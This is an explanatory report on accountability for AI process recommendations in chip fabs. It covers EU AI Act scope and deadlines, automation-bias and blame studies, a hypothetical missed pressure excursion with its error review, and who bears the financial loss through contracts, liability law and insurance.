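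The missing validation also shows that reviewers can miss omissions. A reviewer can check each figure in a specification against the evidence, but she will notice that the agent left out a requirement only if she already knows the requirement exists. An engineer who asks an assistant to draft a control plan for a deposition step has the same problem, and should check the draft against the fab's own list of required items as well as reading it for errors.

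### When the EU AI Act covers a factory system

The EU's AI Act applies across industries, so it covers chip factories in Europe. But its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most process models aren't high-risk.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that EU safety law covers and requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes certain uses in employment and critical infrastructure.

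| Factory system | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts film thickness or recommends a recipe | Normally not | It concerns the product, and the purpose isn't on the list |
| Stops a robot when someone steps into its path | Possibly | It may be a safety component of a machine |
| Performs a safety function in the public water or electricity supply | Yes | Critical infrastructure |
| Assigns tasks according to workers' personal traits, or rates their performance | Yes | Employment |

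The high-risk duties don't depend on how much a mistake would cost. A simple program that scores technicians faces all of them, while a model that could ruin a million dollars' worth of wafers may face none. Intel's agents for ultrapure water would probably fall outside the infrastructure category too, because they serve the fab rather than the public water supply.

If a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 would apply to a system like the one at ENEOS if it were high-risk in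 the EU. The operators' phone calls about stopping that system suggest that they lacked the authority to stop it, or didn't know they had it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't going to be ready in time, according to the law firm Freshfields. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

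The amendments also changed some details of the Act's scope, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case. A company that builds AI into its machines' safety functions should therefore check the amended text before relying on the 2028 date.

### Who has a right to an explanation

In European law, the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act and a related right in data protection law apply to decisions about people. They don't entitle engineers to know how an AI reached a recommendation to scrap a wafer.

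Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask a company what part AI played in a decision about her and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the company based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so operators at a waterworks wouldn't have this right even if the system there were listed.

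The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, so it doesn't cover chamber pressure or film thickness unless someone links them to a person. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, and the EU's Court of Justice held that this information includes an explanation of how the system actually used her data.

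That link is easy to make in a fab. Suppose the software records which engineer released each lot, and a second AI system uses these records to rate the engineers. If management then withholds an engineer's bonus because of a low rating, she could have a right to an explanation under Article 86. She could learn that three scrapped lots lowered her rating, and perhaps that the system used predicted thicknesses. But she wouldn't be entitled to a technical explanation of why the thickness model was wrong about those lots.

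It is also uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, because the article depends on the high-risk category and the EU has postponed the rules that define that category.

For explanations of process decisions, a fab therefore has to rely on its own procedures and its contracts with suppliers. The draft Annex 22 is a useful example, because it says the manufacturer should have and review the training and test documentation even when a supplier built the model. A fab could make access to those documents a condition of purchase, since it has more bargaining power before it buys than after a batch has gone wrong.

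## How blame and sign-off work inside a company

The draft Annex 22 lets drugmakers test an advisory model lightly when a person makes the decision. A fab that does the same depends on that person to catch what the tests missed. Suppose the engineer on the night shift accepts a recommendation to shorten a deposition step, and the film on that lot comes out too thin. The log has her name beside the decision, but it probably doesn't record that she had two minutes to decide, that the latest gauge reading was a day old, or that she needed a production manager's consent to hold the lot.

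The Infineon engineers wanted management to decide before deployment who answers for errors. Requiring an engineer's signature would meet that request, but it could make her answer for mistakes she had no way of catching.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology.

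Her example closest to a factory is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out, and valves that someone had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply. No indicator in the control room showed that these valves were closed. The operators also had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

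Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to blaming only them. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and its designers had decided what the control room would display. A virtual-metrology model that has drifted can mislead an engineer much as that display misled the operators.

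Elish finds another cause in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies the pilot and the autopilot together, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be found at fault. A fab that qualifies a model by itself, without testing whether engineers can catch its errors in the time they have, exposes its engineers to the same blame.

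Elish chose a few famous accidents and looked mainly at American perceptions of them, so her work can't show how often this happens. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the blame fell on the manufacturer. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the software. A fab might conclude that it shouldn't name a culprit in the first few days.

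### Why somebody still has to sign

Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to anyone. It is also practical, because without a named person everyone can blame the software. tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026) describes a company that pointed to its AI when patients sued over denials, although its own staff had approved those denials in large numbers.

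Calling AI software a colleague seems to weaken accountability for its work. A Boston Consulting Group study found that nearly a third of managers in the US, Canada and the EU presented AI as a teammate or employee (Fortune, 2026). PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports that managers who reviewed work from such an "employee" caught fewer mistakes and were 44% more likely to pass it on for further review instead of checking it themselves. One participant's colleagues routinely blamed errors on an AI system called Kevin. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, researcher Emma Wiles recommends making it clear that "every agent is owned by a person".

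### Whether accountability makes people check

A series of flight-simulation experiments measured how much less people check when they have an automated aid. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was right 94% of the time, and the students knew it could be wrong but the gauges never were.

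The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of students followed all six. Even so, students with the aid handled more events correctly overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, so removing the aid would have been a poor solution.

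In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether students would be more careful if they had to justify themselves. They were more careful when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when it was for something narrower, such as speed. A fab that judges its night shift on how quickly it clears alarms may therefore get the disadvantages of accountability without making the shift more careful.

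A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who had to account for their performance.

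Professionals responded less to accountability demands than students did. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline-type demands on pilots in a simulator, the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of these demands, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison afterwards, so conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. None of these experiments tested process engineers, but an engineer who already answers for her step probably resembles the pilots more than the students. If so, one more signature won't make her much more careful, and the fab would do better to give her time and a gauge reading to check the AI's decision.

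### How people judge those who follow or override AI

An engineer's decision also depends on what she expects to happen after a mistake. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults a story about a cancer patient. An AI recommended either the usual dose of a drug or five times that dose, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, so the AI had been wrong if the physician followed it and right if he rejected it. The 1,356 participants in the analysis rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

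*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and added German adults and German physicians. Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| The physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
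| Overrode correct advice to give the usual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed wrong advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overrode correct advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The journal prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

When the AI recommended the usual dose, all four groups judged a physician more harshly for overriding correct advice than for following wrong advice. Among US adults, this gap shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 in three years, though the two experiments recruited people differently. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the later experiment found no meaningful difference between following and overriding. An engineer probably takes the least personal risk when she accepts advice to keep the usual recipe, and the most when she rejects that advice and tries something else.

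The German physicians most closely resemble an engineer's reviewers because they were judging a fellow professional. They were more lenient than the lay groups, but they also preferred the physician who had followed the usual advice.

These stories all end badly, so they don't show how people judge an override that works. Researchers from the Frankfurt School and ESMT Berlin (identified by BlueSky Thinking) tested this with real bonuses. Managers saw the AI's recommendation and set the bonus for the person who had made the decision. They paid people less for going against the advice, even when doing so improved the decision, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*.

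Observers don't always single out the human, however. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people rated an AI's ability to foresee a bad outcome at 68 points and its user's at 38. That user had done nothing wrong, whereas an engineer who signs off has made a decision. Advice from an AI also excuses people almost as much as advice from another person. Participants in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) shifted about two points more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but punished the person who took the advice equally severely in both cases.

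Some professionals worry about overriding AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode it. But *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that radiologists in Britain's National Health Service who were wary at first soon became comfortable disagreeing with their software. They had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. An engineer who can see the maintenance log has a similar advantage.

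The order of work can also affect blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gave 282 mock jurors a case in which a radiologist missed something on a scan. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty if he reviewed the scan once, but only 53% if he reviewed it twice, although he reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. An engineer who records her own judgement before she opens the AI's recommendation would have similar evidence that she thought for herself.

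### What the incentive does to an engineer

An engineer can follow or override the AI's advice, and that advice can be correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. F is the blame for following wrong advice and O is the blame for overriding correct advice.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Good lot, no questions | Scrapped lot, blame F |
| She overrides it | Scrapped lot, blame O | Good lot, and usually nobody notices |

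If she thinks the AI has a probability p of being right, following it carries an expected blame of (1 − p) × F, and overriding it carries p × O. Someone who only wanted to avoid blame would follow the advice whenever

p > F / (F + O)

If an engineer is blamed equally for following wrong advice and for overriding correct advice, she follows advice that is more likely right than wrong. If she is blamed three times as much for overriding correct advice, she follows anything with more than a 25% chance of being right, including a lot of advice she thinks is probably wrong. If she is blamed three times as much for following wrong advice, she ignores advice unless she is at least 75% sure of it, and the fab gets little for its investment.

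The medical ratings allow a rough estimate of her threshold for following advice. If blame is measured as the distance from the top rating of 7, the 2020 figures for the usual dose give F = 1.23 and O = 3.13, so she would follow advice that had at least a 28% chance of being right. The 2023 US figures give 41%. Survey ratings don't measure penalties at work, so only the direction of this result deserves much confidence.

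In a fab, an engineer can often also send the lot for measurement. If she is blamed heavily both for wrongly following the AI and for wrongly overriding it, she will measure everything she can, and the metrology queue will grow even if the fab bought the AI to reduce measurement. Managers can watch for this. They can also look up lots that were saved by an override and give the engineer credit, since these successes normally go unnoticed.

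### Dividing the work before deployment

Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, describe two usual ways manufacturers develop AI. Either engineers teach themselves as the need arises, or an AI team with little knowledge of manufacturing does the work. Both can make decisions hard to trace. A fab can prevent some of this by filling in a table like the one below with people's names before the first recommendation appears.

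| Task | A suitable person | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Own the model and answer for its performance | A manager in the process department, with a data scientist to support her | Model version, training data, latest comparison with the gauge |
| Set the limits | The process engineer for the step | Each limit, the reason for it and the date |
| Accept or reject a recommendation | The engineer on shift | What the screen showed, the decision, the time, and the reason for any rejection |
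| Stop the system | Anyone on shift, including operators, without asking first | Who stopped it, when and why |
| Approve a change to the model | An engineer who didn't make the change | Old and new versions, test results |
| Lead an error review | Someone outside the department | Findings, and who will carry out each correction by when |

Someone from the process side should own the model because they can hold back a version that production doesn't trust. A supplier can maintain the model but can't decide what is good enough for the fab's product. The process engineer needs to limit both the settings and what people may ask for. In Tan and Hoffmann's example, an operator asks a generative assistant for unsafe operating conditions that look more profitable and gets an answer drawn from similar processes elsewhere.

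The person who accepts recommendations also needs enough time to check them. If she receives 120 in a shift and each takes three minutes to check properly, checking them all takes six hours, and she has other work to do. The fab could let the software apply small changes within its bounds and require her signature only on the 20 or so that come close to a limit. Checking those would take an hour. Otherwise, the fab should not treat her signature as evidence that she checked the recommendation.

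tianpan.co recommends logging who approved a decision and when. A log that contains nothing else makes it easy to blame the approver. It should also record what she saw, including the stated confidence and any warning, and how many other alarms were open at the time. The software can record all of this automatically.

### One missed excursion, from alarm to review

In a hypothetical case, the software raises an alarm about the pressure in chamber B at 02:10 on a Tuesday. A technician replaced the sensor there on Monday, so the AI attributes the change to the new sensor and recommends carrying on, with a stated confidence of 94%. The night engineer has eleven other alarms open, and the queue for the metrology tool is five hours long. She accepts the recommendation at 02:12.

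At 09:40, a routine measurement shows a film thickness of 96.4 nanometres, below the lower specification limit of 97. The day engineer stops the chamber and holds the eight lots the chamber has processed since the last good measurement, 200 wafers in all. A technician finds a leaking seal. The model's owner switches off the AI's diagnoses for alarms that follow maintenance, but leaves the alarms on, and saves the log.

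A week later, a quality engineer from another department leads the review and first shows three colleagues the screen as it looked at 02:10, without telling them what happened next. All three say they would have carried on. The log also shows that the AI attributed all of the last 60 alarms after a sensor change to the new sensor and that engineers accepted this 58 times, so almost anyone in the night engineer's place would have done the same as she did.

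The review then turns to the other people named in the table. The model's owner has to explain the 94%, and finds that the training data contained no leak that coincided with maintenance. The process engineer who set the limits had never required a measurement after a sensor change. The production manager had allowed the metrology queue to grow to five hours. The review ends with a new rule. After a sensor change, the software can't recommend carrying on until the gauge has measured a lot, and that lot goes to the front of the queue. The process engineer will test the rule with a deliberate leak on test wafers by the end of the month.

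Reviewers should also see the model's known error rate. Penn State reports that mock jurors in an earlier experiment blamed a radiologist less when they knew how often the AI was wrong. People who assume an AI is nearly perfect will find it hard to understand why anyone would doubt it.

### Error review or punishment

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment. A new law then made reporting compulsory but confidential, and protected those who reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, says that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reported cases of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from at most 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Fear of punishment had almost certainly kept many incidents hidden, though the figures don't show whether flying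 became safer after the change.

Who receives the reports also matters. The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could penalise them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme the following year. For the same reason, someone outside the engineer's department should lead a fab's error reviews, and her manager shouldn't use them in her appraisal.

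Hospitals have found limits to the blame-free approach. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost point to hand washing, which staff often skipped although they knew the rule and the reason for it. They argue that once a hospital has made such a rule easy to follow, it should penalize people who keep breaking it. They did not test penalties, but they identify the cases in which review alone achieves little.

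A fab can draw a similar line. An engineer who falsifies a log entry or repeatedly skips an easy, compulsory check should expect consequences. For less obvious cases, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without looking at easily available contrary evidence from people who have seen the evidence and follow the system anyway. It considers the first group plausibly negligent. The night engineer was in neither group, because the evidence was five hours away. If the gauge reading had been on the next screen, reviewers would have had to ask why she didn't open it and whether eleven other alarms were a good enough reason.

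## Who pays when an AI decision causes a financial loss

The error review produced a new rule for alarms that follow a sensor change, but nobody has yet paid for the 200 wafers from chamber B. Suppose the fab scraps all of them, and each would have sold for €10,000. It loses €2 million, of which €1.2 million was already spent on material and processing and €0.8 million is profit it can't make up later because its machines have no free capacity. All these figures are invented. The AI had recommended carrying on, and the night engineer had accepted.

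The manufacturer owned the wafers, so it bears the whole loss unless a contract, a law or an insurance policy shifts part of it to someone else. The Infineon engineers left open the question of who pays.

### TSMC's contaminated photoresist

A 2019 loss at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, shows the possible scale, although it didn't involve AI. In January of that year, the company discovered that a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns, had contaminated wafers at one of its fabs in Taiwan. The batch came from an outside supplier and contained a foreign polymer. Engineers noticed the effect only when the wafers' yield departed from normal. Engineers could discover a drifted model in the same way.

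TSMC (2019) expected to lose about US$550 million in revenue that quarter and recover about the same amount in the next by replacing the scrapped wafers. Its accounts recorded an estimated loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about US$110 million. Chang, Wu and Huang (2019) had reported a preliminary estimate of NT$6.1 billion, and the note in the accounts doesn't explain the difference. Spare capacity would also help the invented fab. If it could process 200 replacement wafers without displacing other work, it would keep its profit and lose only the €1.2 million.

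It is less clear who paid in the end, as the outcome of TSMC's compensation claim doesn't seem to be public. TSMC said it would seek compensation from the supplier but wouldn't name the company or the sum, according to Taiwan News' *TSMC to seek compensation for defective raw materials* (2019). A local newspaper had reported that TSMC planned to claim NT$4 billion from Dow Chemical. Two months later, in Thomson Reuters' *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019), chief executive C. C. Wei listed stricter tests of incoming material and tighter control of suppliers, but didn't mention compensation in his update on the incident.

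TSMC had a fairly simple argument, because a chemical either meets its specification or it doesn't, and a laboratory can test what is left of the batch. It is much harder to show that a wrong recommendation from an AI system breaches the vendor's contract.

### What the software contract gives back

Contracts usually limit a software vendor's liability in several ways, the most important being a cap on the total the vendor can owe under the contract. Legal Evolution (2022), which examined 880 vendors' standard forms and 289 negotiated agreements, describes a cap and a list of exceptions to it as two of the usual elements. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, reports in its post *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* that most contracts for online software set the cap at 12 months of fees.

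In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack used TermScout's data to show that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, compared with 81% of other online software vendors. The difference is larger for warranties, which are promises about the product that entitle the customer to a remedy if they prove false. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product complies with its documentation, compared with 42% of the other contracts. Among the AI vendors, 92% also claimed rights to use customer data beyond what the service required, against a market average of 63%. A chipmaker that signs such a contract could give the vendor rights to its process data and still bear the loss from a bad AI decision.

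Large providers of general-purpose models have similar terms. According to Reworked, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic disclaim warranties on the accuracy of outputs and exclude liability for consequential losses (the knock-on effects of a failure). They typically cap damages at the preceding 12 months' fees. These figures and terms come from AI products in general, but a supplier that sells process software to a handful of chipmakers probably negotiates more.

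Suppose the example fab pays €200,000 a year for its software. The table shows the most it could recover if it proves the vendor broke the contract, and what happens if it can't.

| Contract terms | Vendor pays at most | Manufacturer keeps at least |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | €2,000,000 | €0 |
| Lost profit excluded, no cap | €1,200,000 | €800,000 |
| Lost profit excluded, cap of €2 million | €1,200,000 | €800,000 |
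| Cap of three years' fees | €600,000 | €1,400,000 |
| Cap of one year's fees | €200,000 | €1,800,000 |
| No breach of contract | €0 | €2,000,000 |

With the usual cap, the fab bears at least 90% of the loss. Excluding lost profit makes no difference in this case, because the €1.2 million in costs alone far exceeds the cap. The exclusion matters only if the fab negotiates a cap above €1.2 million. For example, a buyer who negotiates a €2 million cap but overlooks the exclusion can recover only the €1.2 million in costs, €800,000 less than the cap.

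The last row may well be the most realistic. The software showed 94% confidence when it recommended carrying on, and the vendor could argue that a system that is right 94% of the time can be expected to be wrong six times in 100. Even if the contract promised 94% accuracy, a single error wouldn't breach it. The fab would have to show that the system was wrong more often than promised, or that the vendor had broken some other duty, such as a duty to test the model on leaks that coincide with maintenance.

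The vendor would also point to the engineer's approval. Microsoft's terms, for example, make users responsible for how they use the outputs of its Copilot assistant. German and Austrian law reduce a claim when the injured party shares the fault, and the review had found fault with the fab's own rules and its long metrology queue. If a court blamed the fab for half the loss, the claim would fall to €1 million. The fab would still receive the same €200,000 under the usual cap, but it would lose half of an uncapped claim.

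Vendors have a good reason to cap their liability. If a customer has a 1% chance each year of losing €2 million because of the software, covering that loss costs the vendor an average of €20,000 a year, a tenth of its €200,000 annual fee. If the chance is 10%, the cost equals the fee. One bad update can also cause losses for many customers at once. If a vendor with 50 such customers has no cap and an update costs ten of them €2 million each, it owes €20 million, or two years' revenue. A small vendor would probably go bankrupt before paying, so its promise to cover all losses may be worth less than a capped promise backed by insurance.

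A fab can still ask for more than the standard terms. Business Law Today (2024) recommends warranties on an AI system's performance and accuracy, as well as indemnities, which are promises to cover certain liabilities. An indemnity mainly helps when someone else sues the fab. The fab needs a warranty to recover the cost of its own scrapped wafers, and a liability cap high enough to make the warranty worth enforcing.

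Mack suggests tying warranties to measurable performance, with remedies such as retraining or service credits. For the film, the vendor might promise that 95% of each month's predictions will be within 0.5 nanometres of the gauge reading. The fab should look closely at the exceptions, because a vendor would reasonably want to exclude the first lots after maintenance, and that would remove the warranty for the recommendation that ruined the wafers. Service credits don't help much either, because one month's fee is about €16,700, less than 1% of the loss.

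### The EU directive covers the software but not the wafers

The new EU product liability directive seems as if it might get round the cap. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even when they weren't careless, and they can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

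Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product. A summary by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, explains that this includes AI systems and software that customers use online. A virtual-metrology model is therefore a product under the directive.

But Article 5 gives a right to compensation only to natural persons (human beings). A chipmaker is a company, so it has no claim of its own. An insurer that compensates an injured person can take over that person's claim, but an insurer that compensates the chipmaker has no claim to take over.

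The wafers don't qualify either, because Article 6 excludes damage to property "used exclusively for professional purposes". Even an inventor who personally owned the 200 wafers couldn't claim for them if she processed them only for her business. The definition of a defect is another obstacle. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a four-nanometre error in a thickness model doesn't usually affect anyone's safety.

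The directive is more likely to make the chipmaker pay. Suppose the fab hadn't noticed the thin film, and a chip from one of those wafers failed in a car's brakes and injured the driver. She could claim against both the carmaker and the chipmaker, as the maker of a defective component. The chipmaker would be no less liable to her even though someone else's AI had contributed to the fault. If her claim was plausible, a court could order the chipmaker to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the log from 02:10 that night.

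After paying the driver, the chipmaker could seek reimbursement from other companies liable under the directive. The AI vendor probably wouldn't be liable as a component maker, because its software isn't part of the chip. The chipmaker would then have to rely on its contract with the vendor, where the cap of €200,000 (one year's fees) would apply again, even though it could owe the driver an unlimited sum.

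### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive doesn't replace national contract law or tort law, which covers harm between people or companies even without a contract. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some claims under these national laws easier to prove, for companies as well as individuals.

The proposal left member states to set the rules on who owes what. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. In February 2025, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

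The proposal would probably have helped the chipmaker little. A model that recommends process settings normally isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so the disclosure rules wouldn't have applied. For systems that aren't high-risk, a court could have presumed the causal link only if it found that link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The proposal also didn't cover claims for breach of contract, and the chipmaker's relationship with its vendor is mainly contractual.

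The fab may be able to recover more than the cap allows. Under German law, nobody can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance. German courts also largely refuse to enforce standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, even between companies. If the vendor knew from another customer that its model mistook leaks for sensor faults and didn't tell the fab, the fab would have a good argument that the cap doesn't protect the vendor. An individually negotiated cap is harder to challenge than one in standard terms, so a buyer who bargains for a slightly higher figure may lose some legal protection. The contract may also put disputes under the law of another country, where none of these rules apply.

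To win a tort claim, the fab would have to prove that the vendor was careless and that the carelessness ruined the wafers. The engineer's approval makes the second point harder to prove, because the vendor can argue that the damage resulted from her decision. Contractual caps on liability often cover tort claims too.

### What the engineer could owe

The manufacturer might also try to recover the loss from the engineer who accepted the recommendation. At Infineon's Austrian site, the Employees' Liability Act would limit such a claim according to the engineer's degree of fault. Germany has similar limits, mainly from labour court decisions. The examples in the table are guesses at how a court might classify an engineer's conduct, since there seems to be no published ruling on AI advice.

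| What the engineer did | Likely degree of fault | Austria | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when the contrary evidence was five hours away | Excusable error, or the slightest negligence | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Followed it without opening a gauge reading on the next screen | Slight or ordinary negligence | The court can reduce the sum, even to zero | Employer and employee share the loss |
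| Dismissed repeated leak warnings unread, against a written rule | Gross negligence | The court can reduce the sum, but not to zero | Usually owes everything, but the court can reduce it if it is out of proportion to her pay |
| Ruined the wafers deliberately | Intent | Owes everything | Owes everything |

An Austrian court also considers how much responsibility the job carried, whether the pay reflected it, how much training the employee had, what the working conditions were, and how easily the work leads to damage. The night engineer had eleven other alarms open, which would count in her favour. If her fault was slight, the employer has six months to sue. In Germany, the employer has to prove that the employee was at fault, so a log that records only her name and the time would be weak evidence.

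Even if the engineer were grossly negligent, the manufacturer wouldn't recover its full loss. In 2010, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided the case of a cleaner who tried to silence an alarm on a medical practice's MRI scanner and pressed the emergency button that shuts down the magnet. The repair cost about €31,000. Although the court considered her grossly negligent, it upheld a limit on her liability of €3,840, a year's pay from that job. The law doesn't fix the limit at a year's pay, but if a court chose the same measure for an engineer who earns €70,000, the manufacturer would recover 3.5% of its €2 million loss.

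AI advice can raise or lower an engineer's degree of fault. If she carries on because the AI recommended it, she has an excuse, especially if the fab has told her the system is reliable, but if she carries on despite a warning, she can't say that nothing indicated a problem. So it is safer for her to do what the AI recommends, as the medical studies of blame also suggested. But ignoring a warning isn't automatically negligent. If two out of three alarms turn out to be false, an engineer who checks the pressure trace, finds nothing and records why she carried on has probably been careful enough, even if this alarm was real.

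English law gives employees much less formal protection. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had carelessly reversed into his father, who was also a colleague. The employer's insurer paid the father and then sued the driver in the employer's name. The House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse the money because he had broken a duty of care to his employer. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. An English engineer therefore depends largely on her employer and its insurer choosing not to sue. Most employers would gain little by suing, because she can't pay €2 million and the next engineer who notices a mistake would hesitate to report it.

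### What ordinary insurance covers

A manufacturer's property insurance pays for damage to its own goods and sometimes for interrupted production, while its liability insurance pays claims by others. The scrapped wafers belong to the manufacturer, so it would first turn to its property insurer.

A claim on the manufacturer's own insurance might not succeed. Property policies generally require physical damage and often exclude faulty workmanship or processing errors, which could include a film of the wrong thickness. Large manufacturers also usually have a high deductible. If it were €1 million, the insurer would pay at most half of the loss, even if the policy covered it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks property or cyber policies may cover some interruptions that involve AI, but its example is a failed logistics platform, and a fab whose machines all kept running would have a weaker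 case. TSMC warns investors that its insurance may not always cover all its potential losses.

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers often covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers were in the same position with hacking 20 years ago, and then excluded it from ordinary policies and sold separate cover. Insurers worry that a single AI mistake can lead to thousands of claims. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that goes out of calibration and passes a whole defective production run before anyone notices.

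In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms many US insurers use, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them and an earlier exclusion from the insurer Berkley.

| Exclusion | What it removes | Whom it could affect here |
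|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Claims over injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury from generative AI | The manufacturer, if others suffer harm |
| CG 40 48 | Only the claims over personal or advertising injury, such as defamation | Hardly anyone in a fab |
| CG 35 08 | Claims over injury or property damage from products or completed work | The manufacturer, if bad chips reach customers |
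| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion (2025) | Almost any claim over the use or development of AI, in policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciaries | The software vendor, and the manufacturer's directors |

None of these exclusions affects the claim for the scrapped wafers, because they all apply to liability insurance. They matter if the thin film reaches a customer, though even then they may not apply to a process model. The three standard forms exclude only generative AI, but they define it more broadly than the text and image software most engineers would have in mind. The definition, as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer could argue that a predicted thickness, or a recommendation to carry on, is a response. Before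 renewing the policy, the manufacturer should ask the insurer to state in writing whether the exclusion covers its process model.

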